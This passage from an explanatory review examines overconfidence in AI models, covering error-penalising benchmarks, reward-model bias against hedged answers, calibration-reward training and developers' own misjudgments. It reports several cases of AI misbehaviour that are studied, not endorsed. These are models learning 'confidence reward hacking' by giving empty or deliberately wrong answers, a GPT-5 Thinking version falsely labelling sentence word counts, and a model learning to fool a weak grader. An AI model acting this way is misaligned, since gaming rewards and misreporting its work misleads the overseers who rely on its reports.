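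Either process could therefore have produced a finished model that guesses. To tell which one did, a developer would need to record how often each candidate version abstains, how it scores, and whether it is kept. A better test would randomly assign release teams to see either plain accuracy or a score that penalises errors, then compare the versions they pick. Three of the four people who wrote the Nature article work or have worked at OpenAI. They are well placed to know how a developer makes such choices, but they also have an interest in an explanation that puts much of the blame on benchmarks the whole industry uses.

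### Benchmarks that subtract for errors

The dispute over scoring would matter less if a penalty for errors changed few rankings, and *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) provides a test of this. The researchers work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and used an AI agent to help write 6,000 difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. The researchers tell models to answer only if they are confident.

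Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 36% accuracy because it made fewer errors. The penalty for wrong answers also put Claude 4.5 Haiku above GPT-5, despite its much lower accuracy. Haiku answered 16% of questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, for a score of about −6, while GPT-5 got 49% wrong and scored about −10.

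The winner can also depend on the size of the penalty. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the test but came third on the main score, according to Artificial Analysis. The table combines those scores with the error figures in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently and costs 20 percent more*. The two rivals' accuracy and the scores at a penalty of 9 are approximate because they are calculated from these figures.

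| Model | Right | Wrong | Score if errors cost nothing | Score at a penalty of 1 | Score at a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 57 | 20 | −280 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 55 | 33 | −150 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 46 | 26 | −130 |

Each penalty puts a different model first. The last column is unfair to all three models, since they might have abstained more if told that errors carried such a heavy penalty. It still shows why a single ranking cannot suit every user. Someone looking for quiz answers might sensibly prefer GPT-5.5, while a hospital might prefer Claude or no model.

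With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, a model still gains more from knowing the answer than from admitting it doesn't. Turning a wrong answer into a right one adds two points, while turning it into "I don't know" adds one. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro took first place in November 2025 mainly because it was more accurate. By September 2026, the rankings by main score and by accuracy nearly matched at the top. Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra first on the main score with 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 first on accuracy with 67% and one point behind on the main score. Those figures imply that Fable 5.1 still gave a wrong answer to nearly three-quarters of the questions it didn't get right, so it ranks high because there are fewer such questions rather than because it usually recognises them.

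Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it answered partially or not at all. Used alone, this rate favours models that decline to answer, whereas accuracy favours those that guess. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in September, 1%, but it is a very small model that probably declined almost everything it did not know. Calibration measures have a similar weakness. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, reports calibration error beside accuracy, but Kalai and colleagues note that a model could get every question wrong, state 0% confidence each time and have no calibration error.

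Kalai and colleagues argue that testers should change the main benchmarks, because separate tests of hallucination can't outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing. Some testers have begun to do this. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in the company's main index, and another of its indexes uses multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an option to decline. A developer that wants a high rank on the main index now has some reason to reduce errors, though good results on the other eight tests can offset a poor result on AA-Omniscience.

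Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics have a drawback. A model could learn to abstain perfectly when a question states a 75% threshold but keep guessing when it doesn't, and ordinary users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. Testers would then also need unstated penalties based on how much harm an error would do, and people disagree about that.

### Raters and reward models

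Scoring that ignores wording does not reward a model for sounding sure, but human raters do notice wording. Developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. They then use this model to train the chatbot, or to pick the best of several answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) and *The Polite Liar* (2025) both state that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, but both base this on earlier work, not new measurements.

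Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured the preference directly in five reward models. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers to mathematics and general knowledge questions. A sensible judge should rank a plain correct answer first, a hedged correct answer second, a hedged wrong answer third and a plain wrong answer last. All five models significantly preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. They were also 22.6% worse, on average, at picking the correct answer when it was the hedged one.

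Because the two wrong answers differed only in the hedge, the preference can't be due to a difference in accuracy. This matters because preferring confident answers can be reasonable when a rater can't check them. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models' hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and their unhedged answers 40%, so a rater who knew nothing else should pick the unhedged answer. She would often be misled, since 75% of the wrong answers had no hedge and the wording separated right from wrong only slightly better than chance (an AUROC of 0.56). She could still be acting sensibly on poor information, like the buyers who stayed with a confident adviser after one mistake.

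Fein and colleagues also tried to remove reward models' bias against hedging by finding the pattern in a model's internal activity that distinguishes hedged from plain answers and subtracting it. All five models penalised hedging less afterwards, and their average accuracy on a standard test stayed at 70.1%. A related correction for labels of low, medium or high confidence had mixed results. At full strength, it raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. A weaker correction avoided this drop. Too strong a correction may remove useful information along with the bias.

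Fein and colleagues did not train chatbots with the reward models to test whether the chatbots became more overconfident, and they warn that other parts of training may matter too. Reward models also only approximate human judgment. Their lower scores for hedged answers may come from human raters' preferences or from something else in the training data, such as a shortage of good hedged answers.

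People are much less likely to accept an AI's mistakes when it hedges those mistakes and nothing else. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants accepted 59% of an AI partner's wrong contributions when it stated them plainly, but only 34% when the experimenters added a hedge to exactly those contributions. Acceptance of correct contributions, which carried no hedge, hardly changed.

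A real model's uncertainty doesn't match its errors exactly. In another condition, the AI partner hedged according to its own uncertainty, and 13 of its 42 hedges were on correct contributions. Participants accepted the wrong contributions it had hedged about 16 percentage points less often, and correct contributions overall 18 points less often. Neither change was statistically significant, so the study can't establish that self-hedging does harm. If the pattern is real, users would trust an imperfectly hedging model less when it is right as well as when it is wrong, and its developer might see only that they accept fewer of its suggestions.

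None of these studies tested public preference leaderboards, which rank models by visitors' votes between two anonymous answers. A high rank could reflect accuracy, confident wording, friendliness or length. Operators could measure the effect of confidence by showing some visitors the same pair of answers with a hedge added to one. Accepting an answer also differs from voting for it, because someone may rightly distrust a hedged answer and still appreciate the warning.

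### How far the comparison with convex pay goes

Right-or-wrong scoring resembles a threshold bonus because an answer that just misses scores zero. It also resembles a stock option because the test-taker can't lose points. But the comparison fails when we look at how the expected score changes with the test-taker's confidence. Under plain accuracy, a model that always answers has an expected score of *p*, the probability it assigns to being correct, so the score rises in a straight line. The curve becomes convex, like an option's payoff, when errors carry a penalty and the model may abstain. Its best expected score is then zero up to a threshold level of confidence and rises steeply above it.

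Suppose a model could choose between a fixed score of 0.5 points a question and a test that gives 1 point for each right answer and deducts 3 for each wrong one. Its true chance of being right is 60%, but it believes the chance is 90%. It takes the test because it expects to average 0.6 points a question, but it averages −0.6. A calibrated model with the same ability would take the fixed score. A test with this penalty would therefore attract overconfident models, just as steep commissions attract overconfident salespeople.

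But models don't choose their tests. A developer gives every version the same test and keeps the one that scores best, which is selection by outcome. The same error penalty, though a poor way to recruit, works well here because it has the opposite effect. The overconfident version scores −0.6, while the calibrated one abstains and scores 0, so the developer keeps the calibrated one.

Selecting models by accuracy has a different effect. Suppose three versions of a model each know the answers to 50 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the rest correctly.

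| Version | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Score at a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when unsure | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Guesses, and says it is 20% sure | 60 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Guesses, and says it is 95% sure | 60 | 40 | 60 | 20 |

Scoring on accuracy eliminates the first version but can't separate the second, which is perfectly calibrated on its guesses, from the overconfident third. Nor can an error penalty. A developer who selects on accuracy therefore gets a model that answers everything, but it will be overconfident only if something else favours the third version over the second. Raters who dislike hedging, or reward models that score it lower, would do that. The strongest argument that selection produces overconfidence therefore depends on both accuracy scoring and a bias against hedging, and the evidence for that bias comes mostly from reward models.

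Luck also plays a smaller part here than in Goel and Thakor's promotion contest, where overconfident managers win by taking risks that happen to succeed. A model that guesses at 1,000 questions with a 10% chance on each will get about 100 right, and very rarely fewer than 70. It will almost always beat an equally knowledgeable model that abstains on those questions, because correct answers earn points and errors carry no penalty. Adding questions or repeating the test would make the guessing model's win more certain, whereas the overconfident manager's advantage would fade over repeated contests.

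## Training experiments: rewarding models for accurate confidence

A developer choosing between finished models has to take their self-assessments as they are, but training can change how a model assesses itself. Researchers can also train copies of one model with different rewards and compare the results, an experiment that studies of finished models lack.

### When stated confidence earns nothing

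Developers use reinforcement learning to train many models to reason. The model attempts a question several times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As with a right-or-wrong benchmark, the model's stated confidence does not affect the reward.

Stated confidence may still drift upwards. If a model tends to state higher confidence when it is right, training it to give right answers more often will also make it state high confidence more often, perhaps even on questions it gets wrong. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) goes further and argues that overconfidence is a structural consequence of rewarding whole responses for correctness alone.

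### Subtracting the Brier score

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model states a confidence *q* with each answer, and its reward is the usual 1 or 0 minus the Brier score. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong answer earns −*q*². At 90% confidence, these rewards are 0.99 and −0.81.

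If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its average reward is

*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

Because the Brier score is proper, the model maximises its expected reward by reporting *q* = *p*, and that reward is then *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also gains by giving the answer most likely to be right. If one candidate answer has a 70% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance, honest reports give average rewards of 0.49 and 0.16.

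This reward gives a model little incentive to become more accurate on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 0% to 10% adds 0.1 to the ordinary reward but only 0.01 to this one. The proof shows which behaviour earns the most reward but doesn't show how quickly a model will learn it.

### Accuracy and calibration under RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They trained other copies on 15,000 mathematics problems. They tested every copy on the kind of question it had trained on and on several unfamiliar datasets.

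| Training | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, unfamiliar datasets | Calibration error, unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (HotpotQA test) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (mathematics test) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
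| Mathematics, ordinary reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On familiar questions, the model trained with RLCR came within a percentage point of the accuracy achieved with the ordinary reward, and its calibration error was much lower. On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR roughly halved the calibration error to 0.21, which is still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

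Damani and colleagues write that ordinary training hurts calibration, but in these results it does so only on unfamiliar datasets. On familiar questions, calibration error fell because accuracy rose while confidence was already too high to rise much. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, average confidence on HotpotQA was about 93% before training and nearly 100% afterwards. The ordinary reward may therefore have added a few points to overconfidence that mostly existed before training. Even those points are uncertain, because the researchers asked the untrained model to state its confidence as part of its response, but asked the trained model afterwards.

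RLCR also instructs the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. To separate the effect of this instruction from that of the reward, Damani and colleagues also gave it to the copy with the ordinary reward. That copy's calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR copy to skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. The instruction therefore explains little of the difference between the two copies.

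The method worked less well on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose error on HotpotQA was still 0.23 after RLCR, compared with 0.36 after ordinary training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points to a possible reason. This kind of training uses only the confidence levels that the model states in its own attempts, so a model that always states 95% gets no signal that 40% would have received a higher reward.

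### Knowing and reporting

After ordinary training on HotpotQA, the model nearly always stated a confidence between 90% and 100%, and these figures distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The model may have lacked any information about which answers were right, or its stated confidence may not have reflected the information it had.

Damani and colleagues also recorded the probability that the ordinary copy assigned to the words of its answer. On HotpotQA, these probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the 0.69 of the RLCR copy's stated confidence. The ordinary copy therefore had information about its errors that its stated confidence left out. On mathematics, these probabilities were barely better than chance (0.52), while the RLCR copy's stated confidence reached 0.67, so the calibration reward seems to have done more there than make the model report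 an estimate it already had.

A developer could also leave the reward unchanged and train a second model to judge the first one's answers. On mathematics, such a judge did better than RLCR at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78. On datasets that neither had seen in training, it did slightly worse (0.55 against 0.60), and its calibration error was higher (0.33 against 0.25). This approach also requires running two large models.

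### Answering wrongly on purpose

A language model, unlike a weather forecaster, can influence the outcome it predicts. It chooses the answer, so it can make a prediction of failure come true by answering wrongly. Suppose the only reward is the negative of the Brier score. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.24 if it answers and reports its confidence honestly. If it writes nonsense and states 0% confidence, it gets 0, the highest possible reward.

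Damani and colleagues took a model that answered well and trained it further on the Brier score alone. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made its calibration perfect but reduced its accuracy to zero. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) later called this behaviour confidence reward hacking.

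A reward for correctness prevents this only if it is large enough. Tan and colleagues work out how large. Let a scheme pay *f*(*c*) for a right answer with stated confidence *c*, and *g*(*c*) for a wrong one. A model can't gain by answering wrongly or misreporting its confidence if

- *f* never falls and *g* never rises as confidence increases;
- their slopes satisfy *c* *f*′(*c*) = −(1 − *c*) *g*′(*c*), so that an honest report earns most;
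- a right answer stated with almost no confidence pays at least as much as a wrong one.

The last condition is enough to protect accuracy. When an honest model's chance of being right rises slightly, its expected reward changes in proportion to *f* − *g*, the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. This gap is smallest at zero confidence, so if it isn't negative there, a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward.

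RLCR only just satisfies this condition, since right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. If a developer doubles the Brier penalty, a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one still earns 0. A model that accurately reports its probability *p* of being right then has an expected reward of *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is negative whenever *p* is below one half, so the model earns more by giving a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence to any question it would probably get wrong. If the developer instead replaces the Brier score with the logarithmic score, this threshold rises to about 65%.

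Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with these rewards. The table gives its accuracy on their own version of HotpotQA, also with some paragraphs removed, and on the easiest part of DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
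| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus the logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy HotpotQA questions and by more than half on hard ones. This difference would be expected if the model mostly gives up on questions where its confidence is low. Some of its responses were "Unknown" with zero confidence.

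Models don't always cheat when they have an incentive to. On BigMath, a different mathematics set, the doubled penalty hardly changed accuracy, even on problems the model usually failed. Damani and colleagues saw no hacking when they trained on HotpotQA with the logarithmic score, but they tested that model on questions that included all the evidence, where it had least reason to give up. Tan and colleagues also found almost no loss of accuracy on such questions.

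Limiting how extreme the stated confidence can be keeps the penalties of a scaled-down logarithmic score finite, which makes the score safe. Another remedy is to let the calibration reward change only the part of the response that states the confidence, so that it can't affect the answer. Damani and colleagues tried this with the Brier score on a model that had already had ordinary training. Accuracy stayed at 62%, and the calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.08.

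### Rewards that lean towards confidence or doubt

Some schemes that resist hacking punish overconfidence more than underconfidence. The table gives the average reward that a model with a 60% chance of being right loses when it states a confidence 20 points too high or too low. The values follow from the formulas Tan and colleagues list.

| Scheme | Loss from stating 80% | Loss from stating 40% |
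|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| "Overconfidence-4" | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| "Brier-log hybrid" | 0.077 | 0.038 |

Under every scheme except correctness-only, honest confidence reports still earn the highest reward, so how heavily a scheme punishes overconfidence should matter only when training falls short of honest reporting, as it often does in practice. Across three small models and four datasets, models trained with the correctness-only reward were generally the most overconfident, and overconfidence tended to shrink as the scheme punished it more. The one exception was a model that often failed to put its answers in the required format.

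These comparisons are the best evidence in this field that a reward affects stated confidence. Every copy had to state its confidence during training, including those not rewarded for it, so the copies of each model differed mainly in the reward. The effect also varied by degrees, as the theory predicts. But the experiments show more clearly that rewards can reduce overconfidence than that the ordinary reward creates it, because models may already be overconfident when this training starts. They also measure only the confidence a model states, not its internal estimate.

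A reward scheme that resists hacking doesn't necessarily produce an accurate model. On easy DeepMath problems, the Brier-log hybrid reached only 33% accuracy, compared with 53% for the correctness-only reward, possibly because the hybrid rewards attempts at hard questions even less than RLCR does. When a model has a 10% chance of success, an honest attempt has an expected reward of about 0.005, so the model may have had little incentive to keep trying early in training.

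### Averaging over error penalties

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to build Kalai and colleagues' open rubrics into training. For each question, they drew a confidence threshold at random, told the model the threshold, and applied the matching penalty for errors. The model learned to abstain more often, but it barely adjusted to the threshold. It refused too many questions even when errors carried no penalty, and still made mistakes when told to answer only if certain.

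Their second method worked better. The model always answers and states a confidence. The training program then calculates the reward the model would have earned at every possible threshold if it had answered only when its confidence met that threshold, and averages these rewards. To keep the rewards bounded, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and abstaining at a threshold *t* earns 2*t* − 1.

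Suppose the model states 80% confidence. It answers at every threshold up to 80%, which contributes 0.8 if it is right and −0.8 if it is wrong. It abstains at the thresholds above 80%, which make up a fifth of the range. Abstaining there scores 0.8 on average, so it contributes 0.16. The total is 0.96 for a right answer and −0.64 for a wrong one. RLCR gives the same rewards at 80% confidence, and the two match at every other confidence level too. Subtracting the Brier score is therefore equivalent to training a model for users whose tolerance of errors could be anything.

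Wu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems. On the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition, it scored 62%, compared with 61% for a copy trained with the ordinary reward. Its smoothed calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.30 for the copy. On BeyondAIME, which has 100 harder problems, the error fell from 0.56 to 0.18. The small model also separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5 did (an AUROC of 0.90 against 0.71), though GPT-5 solved far more of the problems and had no special training for this test.

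Ordinary training can produce a good estimate of success that the model never states. Wu and colleagues used an algorithm that trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. When they trained with the ordinary reward for correctness, the critic's predictions on BeyondAIME had a calibration error of 0.06, compared with 0.56 for the model's stated confidence.

The results were weaker outside mathematics. Wu and colleagues tested the trained model on the obscure facts in SimpleQA, where training had greatly reduced its calibration error, from 0.82 to 0.46. They describe this as on par with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but while it is close to Gemini's 0.45, it is well above Grok's 0.31. The model got only 6% of the questions right, so an error of 0.46 means it still stated about 50% confidence on average, too high for a user to rely on.

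### Confidence in the reasoning

RLCR rewards a model for high confidence in a right answer even when the model reached it by bad reasoning. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) asks the model to rate its confidence in its reasoning and in its answer separately, and subtracts a penalty from the RLCR reward. The penalty grows with the difference between the two ratings when the answer is right, and with the confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error after training on mathematics.

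| Model and test | Ordinary reward | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9%, 0.40 | 54.8%, 0.22 | 56.5%, 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other subjects | 47.6%, 0.50 | 46.0%, 0.20 | 47.3%, 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6%, 0.32 | 66.0%, 0.16 | 66.1%, 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B, other subjects | 47.2%, 0.48 | 51.0%, 0.22 | 51.6%, 0.17 |
| Llama-8B, mathematics | 59.5%, 0.35 | 52.1%, 0.29 | 56.7%, 0.25 |
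| Llama-8B, other subjects | 40.5%, 0.53 | 42.1%, 0.28 | 43.3%, 0.19 |

RLCR lowered the Llama model's accuracy in mathematics by more than seven points, although in theory its calibration term does not reduce accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* offers the explanation that, during training, the changes that would improve accuracy can conflict with those that would improve calibration. RL-ARC recovered more than half of the lost accuracy and had the lowest calibration error in every row.

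Some of that gain may come from understatement, which the extra penalty encourages because it makes the reward no longer proper. If both parts of the penalty have a weight of 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right maximises its expected reward by stating about 48% for its answer and 29% for its reasoning. Smaller weights reduce this distortion but don't remove it. The distortion helps a model that is still overconfident, but it could make a well-calibrated one underconfident. Understatement can't explain all of the improvement, since RL-ARC also raised Qwen3's AUROC in mathematics from 0.76 to 0.83.

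### Rewarding an honest report of misconduct

Whereas RLCR concerns whether an answer is right, OpenAI has tested a related reward for a model's account of whether it followed its instructions. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a separate report, called a confession, after its answer. The report lists what the instructions required, assesses whether the answer complied, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty, and the score never affects the reward for the answer.

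In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model failed, but wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as if it had succeeded. In its confession, it admitted that the counts were wrong. In a passage of *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the method to an anonymous tip line on which a wrongdoer can turn himself in, collect a reward and keep what he gained from the offence.

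Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. Read literally, this is a share of all responses, not just those that broke instructions. The model would therefore have failed to confess about 9% of its misconduct if it had misbehaved in half the cases, or 44% if it had misbehaved in a tenth of them. OpenAI also trained a control model without confessions, but the announcement gives no figures for that model, so readers can't tell from the 4.4% alone how much the training achieved.

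Another experiment gives better evidence. OpenAI had a weaker model grade both the answers and the confessions, so that the main model could learn to fool the grader. The weak grader's scores for the answers rose while their true accuracy fell. But the confessions became more honest, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures to comply. OpenAI thinks this happened because telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a story that will convince a judge. That may not hold when the judge can't check the work, because a false claim like "I followed every instruction" would then be as hard to catch as a wrong answer.

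According to OpenAI, nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confessions therefore help with overstatement, where a model claims more than its own information supports, but do little about false beliefs, such as an agent's mistaken expectation that its patch will work. The confessions also contain no probabilities, so nobody can test their calibration.

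### Long tasks, uncheckable answers and the largest models

Hathidara points out that RLCR and similar methods train a model's confidence in single answers, not in an agent's eventual success over many steps. Hathidara did train an agent's confidence in its eventual success, but on simulated household tasks. In a long task, the reward may arrive only at the end, and it doesn't show which step went wrong.

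Wu and colleagues ran into a small version of this problem when they asked their model for a confidence in each step of a solution but marked only the final answer. They first multiplied the step confidences to get an overall confidence. Ten steps at 80% each give about 11%, which is reasonable for a wrong solution, so the model could be overconfident about every step and still earn a good reward. Using the lowest step confidence instead encourages the model to single out its weakest step. This separated sound steps from unsound ones better than multiplying did (an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.74). The steps were written parts of a mathematical solution, so the result may not hold for hours of work on a program.

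Rewarding a model for accurate stated probabilities requires judging whether each answer was right. The experiments mostly used numbers or short phrases, which a program can check. Legal advice or a research plan has no answer key, and a lenient grader would train the model to overstate its confidence. If the grader also passes a fifth of wrong answers, a model that is right 60% of the time will pass 68% of the time, and its expected reward is highest when it states 68%. The error could be larger if confident wording also influences the grader.

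The experiments on stated probabilities used small models, with no more than about 8 billion parameters. OpenAI used a leading model for confessions, but describes that work as a proof of concept with relatively little computation and data. Wu and colleagues note that small models can be easier to calibrate, because a model that knows almost nothing about a subject can safely state low confidence, whereas one that knows half the answers has to distinguish those from the rest. A leading model's training also rewards helpfulness, style and users' preferences. If raters prefer confident answers, rewarding those preferences could work against the calibration term, and none of these experiments tested the two rewards together.

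## Evidence on AI developers: pay, entry and judgments of their own work

The people who train AI models also have to judge how much AI tools speed them up, how quickly their models are improving and whether a model is safe to release. No published study compares the calibration of staff or founders at leading AI companies with that of outsiders, so the evidence about them is indirect. Some of it concerns who enters the field, and some comes from trials that compared developers' estimates with measured results.

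### Equity and the people it attracts

AI companies, like other technology start-ups, commonly pay staff partly in shares or options that vest over several years. Equity appeals most to applicants who expect the company to succeed, so paying this way may attract staff who are more optimistic about the company.

This kind of sorting selects for optimism about a company's value, which differs from optimism about one's own ability or about safety. A researcher who expects AI to be powerful may, for that reason, both expect it to make her employer rich and fear it. Retention could matter more for beliefs about safety. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". If the most worried people tend to leave, those who remain will seem more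 confident on average.

The companies' success also makes overconfidence hard to identify. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, in November 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest such offering ever. Its early employees were either right to value their equity highly or lucky. A fair test would include people who accepted shares in AI companies that failed, as well as the offers that applicants turned down, which companies don't publish. Outsiders also can't tell how much pay, if any, depends on safety. A safety bonus could encourage staff to look for problems, but it would reward a team for finding none if the team itself decided whether it had met the target.

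### Too much optimism without any bias

The people who start a project may be too optimistic even if everyone who considered it was, as a group, unbiased. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines groups whose members care only about the common good and can each launch an initiative alone. If each member acts on her own judgment, the initiative goes ahead more often than it should.

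Suppose a project's true value to the world is −1, and five developers each estimate it independently. Their estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, and each developer goes ahead if her estimate is above zero. Each has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one does is about 58% with five developers and 97% with twenty. Those who go ahead estimate the value at about +0.5 on average, which is 1.5 too high. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the same effect in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

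A developer who understood this would consider which other developers had rejected a project. Suppose she knows that the project is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and her own estimate is +0.5. On that evidence alone, there is a 73% chance that it is worth +1. If she learns that one equally competent developer has rejected it, the chance falls to 34%, and she should reject it too.

This reasoning better explains why a lone developer goes ahead than why a whole industry does. If the project is worth −1, all five developers will go ahead only about once in 10,000 times. When every large company in a field goes ahead, the project may be worthwhile, or the companies may share the same mistaken assumptions. Each may also expect to profit even if the world loses. Or they may be the few among hundreds of potential founders who judged the project worthwhile, but nobody has counted the people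 who considered starting an AI company and decided it was too dangerous.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should defer more to the group. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not clearly support this remedy, as Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede. Too much deference can also block a worthwhile project. If the project were worth +1 and any of the five could veto it, there would be a 58% chance that someone wrongly did.

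### Do optimists become AI experts?

AI Impacts, a group that studies predictions about AI, argues that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to enter the field. It also argues that researchers who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. This selection alone would make experts' predictions too early. In a collection of past predictions, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside AGI. The few people in the collection from outside AI expected it later still.

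AI Impacts acknowledges that expertise could also explain the gap, since AGI researchers may know something that others don't. Its argument is stronger as a warning about averages of public predictions. AI or AGI researchers made 29 of the 41 predictions since 2000 in the collection, so an average mostly reflects the views of people who chose to work on AI.

Recent benchmark results count against the idea that experts are too optimistic about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, reported in 2026 that these results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Experts could still be more optimistic than the public, because the public may underestimate progress even more. But any selection for optimism has not been strong enough to make the typical expert's short-term forecasts too high. However, the institute's panel isn't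 a sample of AI companies' staff, and good benchmark scores don't show when human-level AI will arrive.

### How much faster programmers think AI makes them

A programmer's estimate of how much AI helps her can be checked within weeks, unlike a forecast about human-level AI, which may take decades to check. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested such estimates for METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks. When they used AI, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

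| | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, and even the lower end is far from what the programmers believed. They were better at comparing tasks, an ability called discrimination when it is assessed in AI models. Their forecasts of completion times correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to help most.

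The programmers earned $150 an hour whatever they forecast, so pay doesn't explain the error. They may have found it hard to learn from experience because nobody does the same task twice. A programmer who finishes a task in two hours with AI never sees how long she would have taken without it. The truck drivers, by contrast, saw their actual miles every week.

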